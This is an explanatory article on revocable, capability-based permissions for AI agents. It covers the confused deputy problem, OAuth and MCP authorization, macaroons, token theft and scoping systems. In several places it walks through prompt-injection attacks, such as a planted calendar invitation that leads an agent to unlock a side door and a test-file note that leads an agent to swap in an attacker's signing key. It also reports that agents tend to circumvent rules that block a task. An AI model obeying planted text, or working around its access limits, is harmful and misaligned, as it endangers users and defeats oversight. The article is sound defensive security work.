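# Revocable, capability-based permissions for AI agents and their limits as a security measure

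## What a capability is and why AI agents need limits on access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also read its user's mail, move files, pay bills and operate machines, using rights its user has lent it. In capability-based security, which is one way of organizing these rights, a program can use a resource only if somebody has given it an unforgeable reference to that resource. The approach dates from the shared computers of the 1960s, when programs belonging to different people first had to run side by side on one machine. A permission is revocable if the person who gave it can take it back before it would otherwise end.

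Researchers have returned to capability-based permissions because language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those someone else has planted in the material they read. If nobody can guarantee how an agent will try to act, it makes sense to limit what it can do.

A household agent, for example, might read the householder's calendar, set the heating, and have permission to unlock the front door for a courier between 14:00 and 14:15.

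### From a request to an open door

The householder types into a phone that a courier is due at two, and asks the agent to let them in and to have the house warm by evening. A program called the harness adds this message to the model's context, the running text the model reads, along with a list of tools the model can request. The model can only propose an action, by producing a short piece of text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) write such a proposal as a pair $(t, \mathbf{a})$, where $t$ is the tool and $\mathbf{a}$ its arguments. They study coding agents, which edit and run software, but a household agent works through the same loop.

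The model might first propose reading today's calendar. The harness reads it, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The model then proposes setting the heating to 20 degrees from 17:00. At 14:03 the doorbell rings, the harness adds that event to the context, and the model proposes "unlock" with the argument "front door". The harness sends a command to the lock maker's online service, which signals the lock, and a motor draws back the bolt.

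Until the harness sent that command, the unlocking was only text, and a program could have discarded it. Bouras and colleagues conclude that the harness is the natural place to govern what an agent does. A monitor is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action.

Before the bolt moves, somebody has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is a party that holds rights and is accountable for their use. At 14:20, the right agent can send a request over the right connection, with a valid credential, and still be asking for something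 the householder never allowed.

Giving an agent a tool also doesn't settle which uses of it are allowed. A harness that offers "unlock" lets the agent ask for doors to open, but doesn't determine which doors or when. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the choice of which tools to expose "capability gating" (a different sense of "capability" from the one used here) and contrasts it with authorizing each call with its actual arguments. Checking the form of the arguments isn't enough, because a stranger's bank account number is as well formed as the right one, and "garage door" is as valid a string as "front door".

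### One table, read two ways

The rights in this household fit in a small table, with the subjects (the parties that hold rights) down the side and the resources along the top. Adding a lodger makes the table less trivial.

| | Calendar | Heating | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | read, write | read, set | lock, unlock |
| Household agent | read | read, set | unlock, 14:00–14:15 today |
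| Lodger | none | read | lock, unlock |

Each column is an access control list. The front door's list states what the householder, the agent and the lodger may each do. The lock's software keeps this list and looks up the sender in it when a request arrives. Each row is a list of capabilities. The agent's row holds three, each consisting of a reference to one resource and the operations permitted on it.

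Access lists and capabilities can represent the same table of permissions, but they differ in how a subject refers to a resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that the table, which it takes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson, leaves out this difference. It calls the belief that the two systems are equivalent the Equivalence Myth. In a list-based system, each resource has a list of the subjects that may use it, so the agent needs a separate way to indicate which door it means, usually a name. Anyone who knows the name can use it in a request. A capability is a reference held by the subject that both identifies the door and carries the right to open it. An agent with no reference to the garage door therefore has no way to designate it.

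The two readings also differ in how finely they distinguish subjects. Access control lists are hard to keep up to date when subjects appear and vanish all day, so in practice they name slow-changing subjects such as user accounts. Every program that the householder starts then runs as the householder. Capability systems, as Miller and colleagues describe them, can give each running program its own rights, even one that exists for a minute. This matters for agents because an agent that hands the courier job to a short-lived helper could give the helper access to the door but not the calendar.

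Rights that come with the account are ambient authority. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it, and compare it to a world without keys, where doors open for anyone judged worthy. Opening a file on a Unix computer works this way: the program gives a file name but no credential, and the system grants or refuses access based on the account the program runs under. If the household agent logs in to the smart-home service with the householder's password, it has ambient authority over every device on that account and can control any of them by naming it.

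Levy's *Capability Based Computer Systems* (1984) credits Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT with introducing the concept of a capability. In 1966 they described a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system, under which every computation ran with its own list of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves that whoever presents it has a right to the object it names. Miller and colleagues dislike comparisons with tickets and keys, because a person with a key still chooses a door separately and can copy the key for anyone. In nearly all the capability systems that people have built, the capability is itself the reference to the object and travels only along channels the system controls.

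That objection matters in practice for agents because a language model emits text, which is easy to copy. Bouras and colleagues therefore keep the capabilities in a store outside the model's context. The model still names resources with strings, and the harness checks whether the agent holds a permission that covers the request. They say this makes their design a monitor rather than a strict capability system, since the name of a resource and the right to use it are still separate.

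### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for keeping a resource's name together with the right to use it is a story about a lost billing file. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) calls the story nearly true and sets it at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
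2. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language, which it wrote to a file called STAT in the same directory. To permit this they gave it a "home files license", the right to write to files in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
4. A user came to know that name, ran the compiler, and gave BILL as the file for debugging output.
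5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler held the license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The check worked as designed. It tested whether the compiler could write in SYSX, which it could, but did not test whether the user could.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but people have good reasons to send output there. It could reject SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could reject BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to revise the compiler for each new one. The code was correct until somebody else gave the compiler a license.

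He leaves it to the reader to show that access lists don't solve the problem, hinting that STAT needs protection as well. If Tymshare dropped the blanket license and kept a separate list for each file, the compiler would not be on BILL's list, so the billing records would be safe. But it would have to be on STAT's list, because it writes statistics there. If a user then named STAT as the debugging file, the compiler would again pass the access check and destroy the statistics.

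Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler because it "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it and from its license, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that the compiler used only access it was supposed to have, but for the wrong purpose. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

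With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT, and the user would pass it a reference to the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no reference to BILL could not pass one. Miller and colleagues note that even with capabilities, a program can still misuse its authority if it tries every capability it holds until one works.

### The same fault in an agent

The household agent can repeat the compiler's mistake with no bug in its harness. Suppose it uses the householder's account, and an outsider sends the householder a calendar invitation disguised as a notice from the courier firm. The outsider writes in the description that the driver will now come to the side door at 23:00 and that the door should be unlocked in advance. The agent reads the calendar to find the delivery time, which puts the invitation's text in the same context as the householder's request.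 The model treats the text as an instruction and, at 23:00, proposes "unlock" with the argument "side door". The lock service opens the door because the householder's account has the right to open it.

This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material an agent reads as an instruction. The invitation corresponds to the file name BILL, and the householder's account corresponds to the license. Bouras and colleagues describe the structure in these terms: the harness has the user's privileges, and the model picks the names on which those privileges act. In their example, a planted test file prints an official-looking note that a signing key has changed and that the agent should replace the key in an ordinary source file. The new key belongs to the attacker. The note contains no suspicious command, so a rule that looks for forbidden words would let it through.

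*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where the user lacks a right, the agent has it, and the agent acts on the user's request, as when an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. In the household, an example would be the lodger asking to hear the householder's calendar. The hostile invitation falls outside this definition because the householder has the right to open the side door and the attacker is not a user of the system. Both cases fit the broader definition, in which someone else induces a program to use its legitimate rights for the wrong purpose.

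An agent is in one respect harder to protect than the compiler, because its model receives everything as one stream of text. The compiler's code had separate places for the user's file name and its own, so a programmer could at least have told them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an older attack, a website's database runs data typed into a form as a command. Programmers can stop that attack by sending commands and data separately. Developers of language models train them to discount planted instructions, mark data as data and add detectors, but according to the NCSC, these measures try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing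 AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying it is very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

Narrow permissions help here, but they do not remove the confusion. If the agent can open only the front door, and only from 14:00 to 14:15, the invitation cannot make it open the side door at 23:00. Mellafe Zuvic adds that such a limit works the same whether a hostile message or a tampered model produced the proposal. But a message could still get the agent to open the front door at 14:05 for somebody other than the courier, because the agent has permission to open it then. Bouras and colleagues concede that in their own system, an injection can still misuse authority that somebody deliberately gave to the agent that reads it. Hardy's remedy relied on the compiler matching each reference to its purpose, which a model may fail to do after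 reading a hostile message.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protection, two of which apply directly to AI agents. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges needed for the job, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. To do this, the system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and if it stores the result of a check, it must update that result whenever someone's authority changes.

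The designer of an old-fashioned heating timer can list everything it will need before it runs, because it only reads a clock and a schedule and switches a boiler. An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes, so its needs are harder to list in advance.

Under least privilege, the permissions an agent should get depend on how it plans to do the job. To find out when the courier is coming, the household agent could read the calendar or search the householder's mailbox. The second plan requires access to the mailbox, so a system that trims permissions to fit that plan would grant it. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that least privilege therefore has to begin with the choice of plan. They write $A(\pi)$ for the permissions that a plan $\pi$ requires and $G$ for those available under the current grant, and propose that the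 agent look for a good enough plan with $A(\pi) \subseteq G$ before it requests more. This is sensible, though the agent may have to explore before it knows which plans exist, and exploring also requires permissions.

Complete mediation gets harder at several points. One is identifying the source of a request, since both the householder's words and a stranger's invitation may influence a tool call. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may grant authority. A calendar entry may set the delivery time within the permitted quarter of an hour, but it may not extend the permission to a second door. A monitor that checks only the finished proposal cannot determine which role the information played unless there is a record of where each argument in the call came from.

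A single call can also have effects that the monitor doesn't detect. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a coding agent with permission to run a project's tests. The test program loads the project's code, so the permitted command can run whatever an attacker has hidden there. A household tool named "prepare for guest" might unlock a door, turn off an alarm and message a neighbour, all under one approved name. Effects can also occur well after the permission check. An agent may queue an action, retry it after a timeout or hand it to a helper, and the permission may change before the action runs.

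### The stages of a permission

Every permission goes through four stages: issue, scope, check and withdrawal. In the courier example, the householder issues the permission in the morning, and the lock service must later be able to verify that it is genuine and belongs to this agent. Its scope is one door, one operation and fifteen minutes. Somebody had to choose those limits, and with a window this short, a van stuck in traffic until 14:20 would arrive too late. At 14:03 the monitor checks the proposed call, including the door and time, against the permissions the agent holds.

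If the courier firm cancels at 14:01, the agent's permission can be withdrawn. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that when an owner revokes access to a file somebody is using, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may be severely disruptive. For an agent, the effect of withdrawal depends largely on how far the action has got. If the agent has not yet sent its request, withdrawal stops it. If the request has already reached the lock service, revoking the agent's credential does not cancel it, as Zhou and Zhang point out, and the service itself has to cooperate. If the door has already been unlocked, it stays unlocked until somebody locks it.

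## How permissions are issued, authenticated and passed on

The crudest way to let the household agent open the front door is to give it the householder's password for the lock maker's website. This gives the agent ambient authority, and the lock maker's logs record everything the agent does as the householder's actions. The householder can revoke the agent's access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every phone in the house. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call this kind of sharing impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an unfinished draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry group that develops identity standards). They count a permission as a delegation only if the giver can revoke it separately from any other and can attribute its use to the receiver.

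### From consent to a token

Most online services handle delegation through OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user authorize a program to act for them at a service without giving the program their password. After the user consents, an authorization server, often run by the service itself, issues the program a token. The program presents this digital credential with each request.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to AI agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and a program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. If the lock service is one, the courier permission begins like this:

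1. The harness asks the lock service to open the door but has no token. The service refuses, and its reply leads the harness to the right authorization server and names the scope the request needs.
2. The harness generates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the secret. It opens the householder's browser at the authorization server and sends along the hash, the address of the lock service and the scope.
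3. The householder logs in, reads a consent page and approves.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a one-time code.
5. The harness sends the authorization server the code and the original secret. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 2, and returns an access token.
6. The harness attaches the token to every request it makes to the lock service.

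Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 can't exchange it for a token without the secret, which has never left the harness.

A scope is a short label for a kind of access, such as "files:read". The service that accepts the token decides what each label means. If a lock maker offers only "locks:read" and "locks:control", a householder who wants to let in one courier would have to approve indefinite control of every lock.

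The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, has a more precise format for requests. Its *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023) replaces the label with a structured description, which for the courier might be:

```json
{
  "type": "door_access",
  "actions": ["unlock"],
  "identifier": "front-door",
  "not_before": "2026-10-07T14:00",
  "not_after": "2026-10-07T14:15"
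}
```

The consent page can then show the door and the 15-minute period. But the standard defines only a few common fields, including the actions and the identifier, so the lock maker has to define the "door_access" type and the two time fields, and write the code that enforces them.

The token represents the householder's consent, but the lock service may also need to identify the agent using it. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), the harness can send the authorization server one token for the householder and another for the agent, and receive a third that names the householder as subject and the agent as actor. The lock service can then log that the agent opened the door on the householder's behalf. If the agent passes the job to a helper, the helper becomes the current actor and the agent moves into a nested record of earlier ones. Under the standard, services must ignore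 those earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the record can help a later investigation but doesn't stop a request that has passed through an untrustworthy agent.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 without an authorization framework. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the changes since. The March 2025 revision adopted OAuth, and the June 2025 revision required a client (here, the harness) to name the service for which it wants a token. The latest revision, from July 2026, made six changes to authorization. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that all six apply established OAuth practice to agents and introduce no new concepts.

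An MCP server that supports authorization must check that it is the audience of each token it receives, meaning the server the token was issued for. Suppose a home hub is an MCP server that connects an agent to a lock maker and an alarm firm. The hub must reject a token meant for the alarm firm. It also can't forward the agent's token to the lock maker. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this and requires a separate token from the lock maker's authorization server. Without these rules, any service that received a token could reuse it elsewhere in the householder's name.

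The July revision also addresses the mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks the harness into sending it a code that an honest one issued. The harness must now record which authorization server it expects a reply from and compare that with the issuer named in the reply. However, the revision only recommends that authorization servers include the issuer's name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the harness skips the check and continues.

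The specification leaves a good deal open:

- Authorization as a whole is optional. Servers that communicate over the web "should" follow the rules if they support it. Servers that run on the user's own machine should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This can come close to ambient authority, because the server may use the same credential for every request.
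- It has no standard list of scopes. A server may work out which scopes a call needs from the call's arguments, so a lock maker could require a separate scope for each door, but nothing obliges it to.
- It recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them, and sets no maximum lifetime.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a token doesn't cover a request, the server names the missing scope. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client then asks for a new token that covers that scope and everything it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access halfway through a job, but an agent that starts by reading the thermostat and later needs access to the door ends up with one token for both, unless somebody deliberately starts again.

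Consent does not always come from the person whose data is at stake. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension that lets an organization approve MCP servers centrally, through its staff login system. Employees get the connections at their first login. This removes many repetitive prompts, but an employee may never see the grant that lets an agent read their mail.

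### What operators actually do

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how closely operators follow such rules. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one MCP's opening message, and confirmed 7,973 live servers.

| How the server authenticates clients | Servers | Share |
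|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the team sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database that the operator had meant to keep internal, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records.

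The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The result may not hold for other OAuth servers, because the team tested only those that let any program register itself automatically and excluded those it couldn't test from outside, including 316 behind strict company controls.

Automatic registration caused the most common problems, affecting 96.6% of the servers tested. An authorization server needs the identity of the program asking for access and an address to send the one-time code to. With automatic registration, the program supplies both. An attacker can therefore register a program under a familiar name, give their own address, and send the householder a link to the lock maker's real consent page. If the householder approves, the lock maker sends the code to the attacker. The secret from step 2 doesn't prevent this, because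 the attacker started the process and generated the secret.

The July 2026 revision deprecates this method, though servers can still use it. In the preferred replacement, each program identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes a description that the authorization server can fetch and check.

### Valid tokens in the wrong hands

Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. MCP's core specification also uses bearer tokens. According to MCP's security document, requests made with a stolen token will appear legitimate to the receiving service.

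The theft of tokens from Salesloft in 2025 shows how much this can matter. Salesloft's product Drift runs chatbots on many company websites, and its customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep sales and support records. Between March and June, intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored code. According to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections.

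*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, describes how the intruders used the stolen tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. They counted the records in several categories, exported data in bulk, and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Customers paste credentials into support cases, so one stolen token could lead to access that the token itself never granted. On 9 August the intruders also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

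The attackers exploited no flaw in Salesforce. Its servers received valid tokens with permissions that customers had approved, and answered the queries. CyberScoop quotes Austin Larsen of Google as saying that the theft may have affected more than 700 organizations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the application but did not indicate that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025).

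The theft is relevant to agents even though no language model misbehaved. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers will hold thousands of such tokens, and a break-in there exposes them all.

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes one defence, which is to bind each token to a cryptographic key. The client generates a private and a public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client signs a short statement using the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. A token copied from a log file is therefore useless without the private key.

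Whether this would have stopped the Drift thieves depends on where Salesloft kept the keys. If the keys were stored beside the tokens, the thieves would have taken both. If Salesloft had kept the keys in hardware that signs requests but never releases a key, the thieves could have used the tokens only while they still had access to Drift's systems.

### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

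An agent adds another way for a token to leak. If the token is in the model's context, an attacker can plant an instruction to repeat it in an email, a web address or a request to another tool. Bucci and colleagues doubt that any model will ever reliably protect a secret against a sufficiently clever prompt. The model also doesn't need the token, because the harness can attach it after the model proposes the action.

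Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose a credential wallet, a separate program that holds the private keys and returns only signed or encrypted results. They argue that the keys cannot leak through the model's context because they never enter it. They also recommend that the wallet give the same message every time it refuses a request. Otherwise a hijacked agent could learn the rules by trying many requests and comparing the refusals.

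The wallet prevents theft of the credential more reliably than it prevents misuse. If the wallet signs whatever the agent asks, a hijacked agent can still get it to sign a request to open the door. The attacker cannot use the token later or from elsewhere, but can act through the agent for as long as the hijacking lasts. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of one operation and a custodian carries out only the operation that matches it.

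### Narrowing a permission with a macaroon

An agent may want to give a short-lived helper less access than it has itself. With ordinary OAuth, it must ask the authorization server for a narrower token. A macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, lets the holder narrow the token without contacting anyone.

It relies on a keyed hash, written $\mathrm{HMAC}(\text{key}, \text{message})$, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly compute it without the key or recover the key from the code.

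The lock service has a secret key $k$. It gives the householder's phone a macaroon with the identifier $id$ = "home account 17, all devices" and the signature

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, id).$$

The phone narrows this in three steps before passing it to the agent. It first adds $c_1$ = "device is front door", using the old signature as the key for the new one:

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1).$$

It then adds $c_2$ = "operation is unlock", followed by $c_3$ = "time is 14:00 to 14:15 today":

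$$s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2), \qquad s_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_2, c_3).$$

The agent's harness receives $(id, c_1, c_2, c_3, s_3)$. It does not receive $s_0$, $s_1$ or $s_2$.

At 14:03 the harness sends the macaroon to the lock service along with a request to unlock the front door. The service holds $k$, so it can recompute all four signatures from $id$. If the final result equals $s_3$, nobody has altered the list of restrictions. The service then checks the request against each restriction and unlocks the door only if all three hold. For a request to unlock the side door, the signature would still match, but $c_1$ would fail.

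A hijacked agent that tried to remove the time limit would have to present $(id, c_1, c_2, s_2)$, but it doesn't have $s_2$. It has $s_3$, a hash keyed with $s_2$, and can't compute $s_2$ from it. It can't change the limit to 23:00 either, because the new signature would also require $s_2$.

Adding a restriction requires only $s_3$. To give a helper until 14:10 and no later, the agent computes $s_4 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_3, c_4)$ with $c_4$ = "time is before 14:10". New restrictions can't widen access, because a request must satisfy every one of them. If $P_i$ is the set of requests that the macaroon allows after $i$ restrictions, and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies restriction $c_i$, then

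$$P_i = P_{i-1} \cap C_i \subseteq P_{i-1}.$$

This guarantee depends on the service rejecting any macaroon that contains a restriction it can't interpret. If the service ignored restrictions it didn't recognize, a misspelled time limit would have no effect.

Narrowing also restricts only the receiver. The phone still has $s_0$ and can control every device in the house. A macaroon is a bearer token by default, so anyone with a stolen copy of the courier's macaroon could open the front door between 14:00 and 14:15.

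Because checking a macaroon requires $k$, the lock maker can't let another company verify one without also letting it create them. Digital certificates avoid this, since the issuer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Bucci and colleagues say certificates take more computation than keyed hashes, particularly for long chains, and suggest keyed hashes where the difference matters.

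### Chains of agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building delegation on the login systems people already use. To the token that identifies the user, the scheme adds a token that identifies the agent and a delegation token that links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A service can then check which agent is calling and who is responsible for it.

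The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, by Bucci and colleagues, puts less weight on identity. It proposes that services require proof that a request is authorized, whereas most services now check who is making it. In the draft's example, Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave. Each delegation grants no more access than the one before, and the person who made it can revoke it. When Dave makes a request, the service checks every delegation in the chain. If Dave misuses the access, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible, so Alice never needs to know who Dave is.

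They admit that this works less well when Dave is a program that exists for a few seconds. Nobody can punish it, and it seems unfair to hold whoever wrote the original prompt responsible if the prompt was innocuous.

The travel example in Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal applies such a chain to money. A user gives a coordinating agent named Atlas a budget of \$5,000 for a trip to Paris, and Atlas gives a flight-booking agent \$1,500 of it. The airline can check that \$1,500 is less than \$5,000 and accept the token. But if Atlas gave \$1,500 to each of the four agents working for it, every link would pass the check and together they could spend \$6,000. Attenuation limits each branch separately, so limiting the total also requires a running count. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets and past actions across a session.

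Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding agents to delegate makes systems less secure. If Bob can't give a program a narrow permission, he can give it his own credential, which probably allows more than the program needs, or he can pass its requests along as if they were his, and the logs then show only Bob. Bucci and colleagues expect agents to get around a ban in these ways more readily than people, because agents often circumvent rules that get in the way of a task. This is a good argument for making narrow delegation easy, though a ban may still help if the credentials are kept in a wallet that the agent can't open, since the agent then has no credential to share.

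### What a valid signature proves

By 14:03 the lock service has verified that the authorization server issued the token for this service, nobody has altered it, each link in the chain narrowed the permissions granted by the one before, and the sender has the right key. These checks would also pass if malicious text in a calendar entry had caused the model to send the request to open the door.

A key-bound token doesn't prove that the request arrived as the sender wrote it. Under the IETF standard, the client signs a statement that covers the web address, the type of request, the time and the token, but not the body of the request. MCP clients generally send every tool call to the same address, with the tool and its arguments in the body, so the signed statements for "unlock the front door" and "read the thermostat" would differ only in the time and a serial number. Encryption protects the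 body as it crosses the network, but a compromised program inside the harness could change "front door" to "garage door" before sending it, and the signature would still be valid.

Some designs also sign the operation. Zhou and Zhang cite AIP, which uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific calls. The lock service can then check that the householder, or an agent acting for them, authorized unlocking this door at this time, but it can't check whether the person at the door is the courier.

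### Can capabilities be kept from spreading?

If every holder can pass a capability on, the original owner may lose track of who has it. Boebert gave this objection a precise form in 1984, using the military rule that a program cleared for secret material may read less sensitive files but must not write to them, in case it leaks secrets. Take a machine that stores capabilities in memory alongside ordinary data:

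1. A program with low clearance holds a capability to write to a low-security file. It stores a copy of that capability in the file itself.
2. A program with high clearance reads the file, as the rule allows, and obtains the capability.
3. The high-clearance program can now write secrets into the low-security file.

Boebert concluded that a capability machine can't enforce the rule unless its designers add something to it. Others read this more broadly as evidence that capability systems can't confine a program, which means preventing it from passing data or access to outsiders.

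Miller, Yee and Shapiro replied in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the argument works only if reading data also yields capabilities. In the systems they defend, the high-clearance program can have the right to read data from the file without the right to take capabilities from it, and step 2 then gives it a meaningless string of bits. A program can pass on a capability only if it holds that capability and has a channel to the receiver that carries capabilities. Whoever sets up a program decides which channels it starts with, and so can confine it.

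The reply is convincing for an operating system, which can keep capabilities where programs can't read or copy them as data. OAuth tokens and macaroons are strings of characters, so they can pass through any channel that carries text. This is the situation Boebert described. Keeping tokens in a wallet outside the model's context restores some of the separation, and binding them to keys makes a copied token useless without the key. Neither measure stops a program that has no token from asking one that does to act on its behalf.

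## Deciding how much access to grant

A service can verify that a permission is genuine, but somebody still has to decide what it should allow. The courier is an easy case because the householder can specify access to one door for fifteen minutes. For other jobs, nobody knows what access the agent needs until it has started work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to carry out the actions listed in a certain email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to them on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent needs to read other emails and send Slack messages, neither of which the user mentioned. If the grant covers only the original request, the agent can't finish the job, but a grant that covers anything the email might ask for would also let the agent follow an attacker's instructions.

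Services often don't offer permissions narrow enough for an agent's task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard permission to send a Slack message typically lets the holder message anyone in the workspace.

The 2026 survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five levels at which a designer can narrow access. For the household agent, the designer could hide the garage-door tool, allow "unlock" only at the step that needs it, fix its argument to "front door", return only the delivery time from the calendar, and give a helper access to the door but not the heating. The survey also argues that tests of such limits should count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. If tests counted only prevented attacks, a system that refused every action would get a perfect score.

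### From a whole calendar to one month

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) starts with the example of an agent that has to create one calendar event. Current systems typically give the agent access to the calendar's whole API, the interface through which programs use a service. The agent could also read, change or delete every other event.

In AC4A, a permission pairs a resource with an action. The calendar's developer arranges its resources as a tree in which years contain months and months contain days. Permission to read June 2026 covers every day in June, but it doesn't cover July or allow the agent to create an event. AC4A checks each call as follows:

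1. The agent proposes a call, such as "list events from 20 June to 10 July".
2. A permission function, which the developer also writes, translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it needs.
3. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those it needs.
4. If anything remains, AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what was missing.

If $N$ is the set of resources the call needs for one action, and $H_1, \dots, H_n$ are the sets the agent already has for that action, the remainder is

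$$R = N \setminus (H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_n),$$

and the call goes ahead only if $R$ is empty. An agent with read access to June would be missing 1 to 10 July.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The booking agent began with no permissions. AC4A blocked it from reading the calendar for June 2026 until the user granted access, then blocked a request to read July and an attempt to add an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights once it had read access to them, but it needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the credit card. A version for agents that use a web browser covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw it.

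The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand and did not measure error rates. Their demonstration shows that AC4A can enforce limits this narrow, but not how often those limits would interfere with ordinary work.

Someone also has to write the permission function and keep it up to date, which Sharma and Grossman consider the system's biggest practical limitation. If the function reports that a call needs only January when the call also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. Some limits are awkward to express. To allow purchases under \$200, a developer would have to define such purchases as a separate kind of resource. Permission to change one event on a given day also lets the agent delete another event on the same day.

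AC4A enforces whatever permissions it receives. It doesn't determine which ones a task should have.

### Rules written by hand

The most direct way to set the scope is to have someone who knows the tools and the task write down what the agent may do. Others can read these fixed rules before the agent runs, and no planted instruction can change them. Their weakness is that they also apply to tasks the writer never considered.

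Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested an agent under different sets of rules on 20 file and email tasks, such as backing up important files, with five runs of each. With no rules, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. It completed none under strict rules that banned every change to files or mail, because every task involved writing something. Under looser rules that banned only deletion, it completed an average of 12.2, but those rules also let it forward emails when it shouldn't have.

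Hand-written rules work better when the same job comes up repeatedly. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock suggests writing one template for each kind of task. A template for a nightly accounting job might let the agent read three tables and post to one channel. Each run then gets only the access that the template allows and that the person who started the run also has.

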